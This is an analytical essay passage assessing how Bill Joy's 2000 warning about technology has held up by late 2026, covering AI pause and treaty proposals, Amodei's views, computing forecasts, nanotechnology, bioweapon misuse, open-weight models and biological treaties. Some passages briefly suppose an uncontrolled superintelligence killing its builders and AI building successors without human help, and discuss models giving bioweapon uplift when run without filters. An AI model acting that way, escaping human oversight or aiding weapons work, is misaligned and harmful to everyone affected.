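Recent advocates of pausing or stopping AI have thought harder about enforcement than Joy, who soon doubted his own proposal for unpublished patents. The draft cites a 1951 American law that lets the government forbid inventors to disclose or even use their inventions. Officials have issued hundreds of orders under it on cryptography alone. Another precedent is the 1946 law that made information about atomic weapons secret by default. The courts have not settled whether the American constitution allows the government to treat privately generated information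 this way. A 1979 case over an article on the hydrogen bomb could have decided the question, but the government dropped it. A ban on publishing or teaching AI research would raise the same question.

Unlike Joy, Scher and colleagues apologise for restricting research, which they call "normally a bad idea". They confine the ban to one field and describe what might end it. They can be more precise partly because they fear one invention, whereas Joy tried to cover three fields.

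### Influence or resemblance

The documents contain little sign that Joy influenced these campaigns. The notes to the Future of Life Institute letter cite Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and works by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, but not Joy. He is also absent from the draft treaty's 87 references, which include a paper on AI races by Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. The draft uses the word "relinquishment" only for a penalty that might require a country that breaks the rules to give up AI hardware.

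The environmental writer Bill McKibben took part in both debates. In his 2003 book *Enough*, he warned about AI, robotics and human genetic engineering. When the pause letter appeared in 2023, he recalled the book in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient* and supported slowing down. He argued that people's ability to decide not to build something may be their "highest calling". This is very close to Joy's idea of relinquishment, but McKibben did not mention Joy there.

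Missing citations are weak evidence that Joy had no influence, since open letters have few notes and people absorb ideas without remembering where they came from. Joy could also have had an indirect influence through Bostrom, who thanked him for discussions in 2002. But Bostrom rejected relinquishment, so he would more likely have passed on Joy's sense of danger than his remedy. Some of the resemblance may come from a shared model, the Manhattan Project. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, announced the pause letter in the same issue as an item on the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, two appeals of 1945 in which Manhattan Project scientists tried to restrain the use of the atomic bomb. Joy had drawn on the same project for his warning, and it is a likely example for anyone looking for scientists who tried to restrain their own invention.

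The best documented case of Joy's influence on the AI debate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that he had read Joy's article when it came out and that it had "a profound impact" on him. He drew on Joy to discuss the misuse of AI but thought him too pessimistic and did not accept his remedy of broad relinquishment.

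### The objection that rivals would continue

In the same essay, Amodei called stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, its competitors would build it almost as soon. Even if every company in the democratic countries stopped, he said, authoritarian countries would continue. He saw no way to persuade them to stop, because AI has economic and military value and there is no meaningful way to enforce a halt. Joy had faced a version of this problem in 2000, when he doubted that anyone could restrain commercial development.

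Amodei has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since his company would lose a great deal if governments stopped AI development. His argument therefore needs careful examination, but his interest does not make it wrong. Elon Musk's career since 2023 supports it. He signed the pause letter but also started his own AI company, and Scher and colleagues report that he explained his part in the race by saying it would happen without him.

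Supporters of a treaty accept much of the argument. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even an agreement between the United States and China would gain only a couple of years unless the two countries enforced it elsewhere. Unlike Amodei, Scher and colleagues think rivals could reach an agreement. In their view, an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else, so a government that understood this would have no reason to cheat.

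Much therefore depends on what governments believe. Governments that expect superintelligence to obey its owner have a strong reason to keep racing, because the winner would gain enormous power. If they expect it to kill everyone, they have nothing to gain by winning and mainly need proof that their rivals have stopped. Their beliefs will probably fall somewhere in between, which is the hard case. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to make leaders stop. That is reasonable, but leaders may disagree. In the simplest version of Bostrom's 2026 model, people should accept a far higher risk in exchange for much longer lives.

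Amodei's claim about enforcement is weaker. He wants to slow authoritarian countries by denying them chips and the machines that make them, and he writes that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work". If governments can keep chips away from a country that badly wants them, chips must be reasonably easy to track, and a treaty would also depend on that. A treaty would still be harder to achieve, because export controls need cooperation only from the countries that supply the technology, while a treaty would require the United States and China to admit each other's inspectors. China is also developing its own chip industry, which will make export controls less effective over time.

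In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the 2023 letter a mistake, but he also accuses Amodei of committing himself to a race by declaring that others would go ahead regardless. He supports the export controls but thinks that treating China so much as an adversary makes a good outcome less likely. His criticism has some merit, because predicting that nobody will cooperate can discourage the attempts at cooperation that would test the prediction.

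Supporters of a pause also point to technologies that societies have restrained. The Future of Life Institute letter lists human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, and experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. McKibben adds nuclear and biological weapons. These examples show that people do not always build whatever they can, but few of these technologies offered anything like the money at stake in AI, which Amodei puts at trillions of dollars a year. Nuclear weapons did offer a decisive military advantage, and countries limited how many states acquired them but did not stop their development.

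### Where the demands stand in late 2026

Amodei changed his position within the year. On 12 September 2026, he called on AI companies to slow the development of powerful systems, as Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) reported. By 1 December, he had proposed legislation to slow advanced AI. This is hard to reconcile with his January essay unless he means only a modest slowdown, like the "slight moderation" he allowed for then. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), AI safety experts objected that his proposal would still allow dangerous progress.

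Some American politicians want much more. According to The Nation, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March for a moratorium on building data centres. On 23 September, lawmakers including Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Common Dreams reported in December that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were still pushing for the ban, along with a pause in advanced AI development until federal safeguards were in place.

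The permanent ban goes further than the 2025 statement, under which development could resume. It is closer to Joy's remark that some knowledge "is best forgone", although it applies to a kind of machine, not to knowledge in general. It is also open to Bostrom's old objection that giving up a technology forever could itself be an existential disaster.

Campaigners want governments to act before a catastrophe. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argued against waiting for another warning shot. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported that calls to end the race grew again in November after Meta's chief declared that superintelligence was arriving.

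An American law would not resolve Amodei's January objection, because it would not bind China or any other rival. World leaders called for pacing and coordination at the United Nations in September. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wrote that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

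## Which of Joy's predictions and arguments held up

In 2000, Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years, but they have not been built. He also expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and thought they might make an intelligent robot possible by then. The deadline for those two forecasts is about four years away.

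### Computing power

A millionfold gain is about twenty doublings (2^20 = 1,048,576), so achieving it in 30 years requires doubling every 18 months. On that schedule, a computer in December 2026 should be about 225,000 times as fast as a PC from 2000.

The measured gain in speed depends on the number format. Intel's 1 GHz Pentium III, one of the fastest PC chips on sale when the essay appeared, could do at most about 4 billion calculations a second on 32-bit numbers. Nvidia rates its RTX 5090, a 2025 graphics card for home computers, at about 105 trillion a second in the same format, or about 26,000 times as many. Home computers would have to become nearly forty times faster again by 2030 to reach a millionfold gain.

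Chips built for AI do more calculations per second because they use shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 10^15 calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, 250,000 times the Pentium's rate on 32-bit numbers. By this measure the industry is ahead of Joy's schedule, but the comparison favors his prediction because the numbers are half as long and one H100 costs around $31,000.

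Joy was wrong about how computers would become more powerful. He expected molecular electronics to mature quickly and become enormously lucrative before 2010, but chipmakers kept shrinking silicon transistors and put more processors on each chip. AI developers also linked chips on a scale he did not foresee. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips has roughly the raw speed of 25 billion Pentium IIIs.

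### Intelligence without robots

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. Later that year, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The intellectual half of Joy's forecast has largely come true before the date he gave, though AI systems still fall short of good professionals on some long, open-ended tasks.

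The physical half of Joy's prediction has not held up, because no robot can build a copy of itself from raw materials. Joy thought that once an intelligent robot existed, it would be "only a small step to a robot species" that makes improved copies of itself. So far the copying has happened in software. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of copies of it, and he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation without human help.

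Joy thought software that copies itself across computer networks was less dangerous than technologies that replicate in the physical world. That was reasonable for the computer viruses of 2000, but not for software that can write programs, operate laboratory equipment and pay people to do things for it.

### Assemblers and gray goo

The economic policy writer James Pethokoukis points out in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* that Joy's nanomachines are still science fiction. The nanotechnology that has arrived is mostly materials science, such as nanoparticles in waterproof fabrics, scratch-resistant coatings and engine lubricants.

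Gray goo depends on exponential growth. In Drexler's illustration, a machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds would have more than 68 billion descendants after ten hours if raw materials did not run out. But in a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, Drexler argued that self-replicating machines are needlessly complex and inefficient for manufacturing, and that fixed, specialised machines could do the work. That year he also said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo", because the fears it inspired had hindered research on nanotechnology that does not copy itself. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* called visions of Earth-devouring nanomachines "probably wide of the mark".

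Drexler's argument is a better answer to the fear of an accident than to the fear of an attack, since someone who wanted a weapon would not care that it was an inefficient way to make things. But nobody knows how to build such a weapon, so this part of Joy's alarm was at least premature. His own essay contained a reason for doubt. After his early enthusiasm for nanotechnology, physicists had convinced him that it might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind when he heard that molecular electronics had become practical, but a circuit made of molecules is a long way from a machine that can build copies of itself.

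### Mass destruction by individuals

Joy's fear that a few people could cause mass destruction has held up better. Amodei named the part of his essay on destructive misuse after a phrase of Joy's, "a surprising and terrible empowerment", and quoted him at length. He added that such attacks have been rare because mass killing takes both motive and ability, which seldom occur together. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill and discipline, but Amodei fears that AI could give such a person the skill of a virologist.

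Joy wrote that knowledge alone would be enough to enable mass destruction, but much of the necessary knowledge has been public for years without that result. The genome of the 1918 influenza virus, whose publication Joy later condemned, has been available since 2005, and there is no known case of anyone making a weapon from it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people by releasing sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but failed, even though one member was trained in virology. Such people lacked practical skill, which is hard to get from a published genome but which a patient tutor might teach over weeks or months.

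The evidence that AI can be that tutor comes largely from AI companies. According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 showed that AI models might already be helping substantially in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". The company therefore released Claude Opus 4 and later models with extra safeguards. By January 2026 it believed that models without safeguards were approaching the point where someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, could get through the whole process of making a biological weapon with their help.

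These findings are serious, but they do not show how likely an attack is. Tripling a chance of one in 10,000 makes it only three in 10,000, and Amodei does not say what the starting chance was. He also acknowledges that people have used language models in attacks, but not in biological ones.

Sceptics first argued that models only repeated what people could find on Google. When that became hard to defend, they argued that models gave theoretical information but could not help anyone obtain a weapon. Others point to safeguards outside AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Amodei supports screening but notes that the United States does not require it, and he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the 1918 flu sequence.

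Amodei thinks the best objection is that violent people may not want a weapon that could infect them, is hard to aim at particular victims and takes months of patient work. He calls this "very flimsy protection", because it has to fail only once and because ideologically motivated terrorists do prepare for a long time. Even so, he would bet against an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible. The objection therefore affects how urgent the danger is more than whether it exists.

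### Large to train, small to copy

Joy's expectation that people would not need large facilities is wrong about training the best AI models but closer to right about running a model that someone else has trained. Moonshot, a Chinese company, gives away the trained parameters of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. If each parameter is compressed to half a byte, the model takes up 1.4 trillion bytes, about the memory of 18 H100 chips. Those chips would cost a little over half a million dollars, and people can also rent them by the hour. The model is too large for a home computer, but a small group could easily afford to run it.

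Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model had first reached the benchmark score of each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found that the gap had averaged four months since January.

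Closed models can be further ahead than this suggests because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Models with equal benchmark scores also may not be equally good at helping to make weapons. But the gap is short enough to matter for misuse. Anthropic filters its models' answers to block help with biological weapons, which in some cases adds nearly 5 percent to the cost of running them. Someone who downloads a model can run it without a filter. Joy wrote of dangerous ideas that "once they are out, they are out", and this applies to a model's parameters too.

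Governments cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. If they want to keep a dangerous ability from individuals, they have to act before someone releases the model's parameters.

### Whether defence can keep up

Joy rejected defensive shields in every field he feared because he thought they would come too late and be too dangerous, but biology and computer security are quite different.

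In biology, the objection that defences come too late is still strong. A pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop vaccines and treatments, and get them to huge numbers of people. Amodei thinks that unless this response is extremely fast, much of the damage will already be done, so he expects prevention to remain the main protection for now.

Joy's objection that defences are themselves dangerous does not hold for many of those Amodei recommends. Joy feared that a nanotechnological immune system might attack the biosphere, but masks, air purifiers and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect rooms cannot. A stockpile of masks is useful against many diseases and does not help an attacker. Some of Joy's worry does apply to vaccine research, which can involve handling dangerous pathogens.

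Defenders have better prospects in computer security. They can use AI to find a flaw before attackers do, write a fix once and send it to millions of machines. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the top open-weight model in this field, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If the companies with the best models share them with defenders first, software makers may have roughly that long to fix the flaws the models find before attackers can use open-weight models to find them too.

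The head start helps only if people install the fixes, and many hospitals, factories and small firms rarely update their old software. That lead could also shrink. In May 2026 Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released a model that competed with leading American ones. Attackers, including state-sponsored spies, have already used AI on a large scale. Amodei still has some hope that defence against cyberattacks could keep pace with enough investment, and he considers them much less likely than biological attacks to kill people. Joy's pessimism about defence therefore holds up best for biological attacks, where a failed defence would kill the most people.

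### The "shining example"

Joy's main evidence that relinquishment could work was the American decision to give up biological weapons and then the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in violation of the treaty.

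The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could have caught this. Governments negotiated for years over an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The lack of inspections undermines a central part of Joy's plan. He wanted to police GNR with a larger version of the convention's verification regime, but no such regime existed when he wrote. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which he mentioned only in passing, does have inspectors and would have been a better model.

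The convention also differs from relinquishment because it bans weapons but lets countries study pathogens for peaceful purposes. It limits how people may use knowledge more than what they may learn. The United States could give up biological weapons more easily because it still had nuclear ones, whereas companies that gave up advanced AI would have no comparable substitute.

Still, the United States gave up biological weapons because it judged that it was safer without a weapon others could easily copy, and that reasoning held even though the Soviet Union cheated. Amodei is skeptical of most international cooperation on AI, but he thinks biological weapons may be a narrow exception because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks.

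### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, a more recent case, fit Joy's proposal better. Many of the molecules of life, including DNA and proteins, have a handedness, like a left or right glove. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite versions. Enzymes that break down ordinary organisms might not work on it, so it could spread undigested. In the worst case, it could crowd out all other life on Earth. This is the closest thing in current science to gray goo, although it would come from biology, not nanotechnology.

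In December 2024, 38 scientists called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe, and asked funders not to support attempts. Some of the signatories, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and stopped, which is roughly what Joy had said he would do if his own work came to seem dangerous.

The accompanying report estimated that someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. In January 2026 Amodei still described mirror organisms as hypothetical and very difficult to make, but he worried that a far more capable AI might discover how to make them much sooner and help someone do so. The scientists' call depends on researchers and funders complying, so it is too early to say that it has worked.

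The limit on creating mirror bacteria does show that scientists will sometimes give up a line of research before a disaster, which Joy's history of the atomic bomb gave little reason to expect. But conditions were unusually favourable. Few laboratories had the skills, and there was no commercial need for a whole mirror bacterium, since researchers can make useful mirror molecules, such as longer-lasting medicines, without one. The limit is also narrow enough that Kurzweil could have accepted it as fine-grained relinquishment.

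### How later writers judged the essay

Pethokoukis sees the essay as a symbol of America's turn from optimism about technology to pessimism. *Wired* had been the optimists' leading magazine and was still promising "ultraprosperity" in September 1999. It published Joy's warning just after the Nasdaq share index peaked. But Pethokoukis denies that the essay was prescient. He finds gene editing more promising than frightening and thinks AI had only recently become powerful enough to justify a serious debate, mostly about jobs.

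This is a plausible description of the mood, but the timing does not show that Joy caused the change. Pethokoukis lists the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Iraq War and the financial crisis among later events, and any of them would have done more to darken the public mood than a magazine article. His view of AI also soon became outdated, since by 2026 the debate had spread well beyond jobs.

Pethokoukis also charges that Joy may have helped to hold nanotechnology back. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, an American research programme begun in 2000, never pursued the kind of machines Drexler had described, "possibly due to concerns" like those in Joy's essay. To show how much a delay could cost, Pethokoukis quotes Eli Dourado, who calculated in a 2022 essay in Works in Progress that even a 1 percent chance of nanotechnology doubling world output would make it worth about a trillion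 dollars to bring the technology forward by one year.

If Joy did have this effect, the absence of assemblers is weaker evidence against his forecast, because he would have helped prevent what he predicted. But Pethokoukis offers no document linking the programme's choices to the essay, and there was a simpler reason for caution, since the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines were chemically impossible. No other country has built assemblers either.

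The science writer Philip Ball also begins with Joy in *Techno-pipe dreams*, but he warns readers not to fall again for Silicon Valley's "magical thinking". The criticism fits Joy's treatment of nanotechnology, since he accepted its promoters' claims about what it could do and presented them as a threat. It fits AI less well, because AI systems have since done much of what their promoters promised. Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter* makes the related point that Kurzweil's forecast of a technological turning point in 2045 depends on more than the recent progress in AI.

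Woudhuysen, a hostile critic, conceded in *Tidings of Joy (NOT)* that Joy's views had become "completely mainstream", citing warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. But the popularity of Joy's fears is not evidence that they are correct.

The best defence of Joy comes from Amodei, who called the issues in the essay "surprisingly prescient". He bases this on Joy's argument that destructive ability would spread to individuals, which is the part that the evidence since 2025 supports most. He does not defend the nanotechnology forecasts. His testimony on misuse is somewhat credible because he has no obvious commercial reason to say that his own products could help someone kill millions of people.
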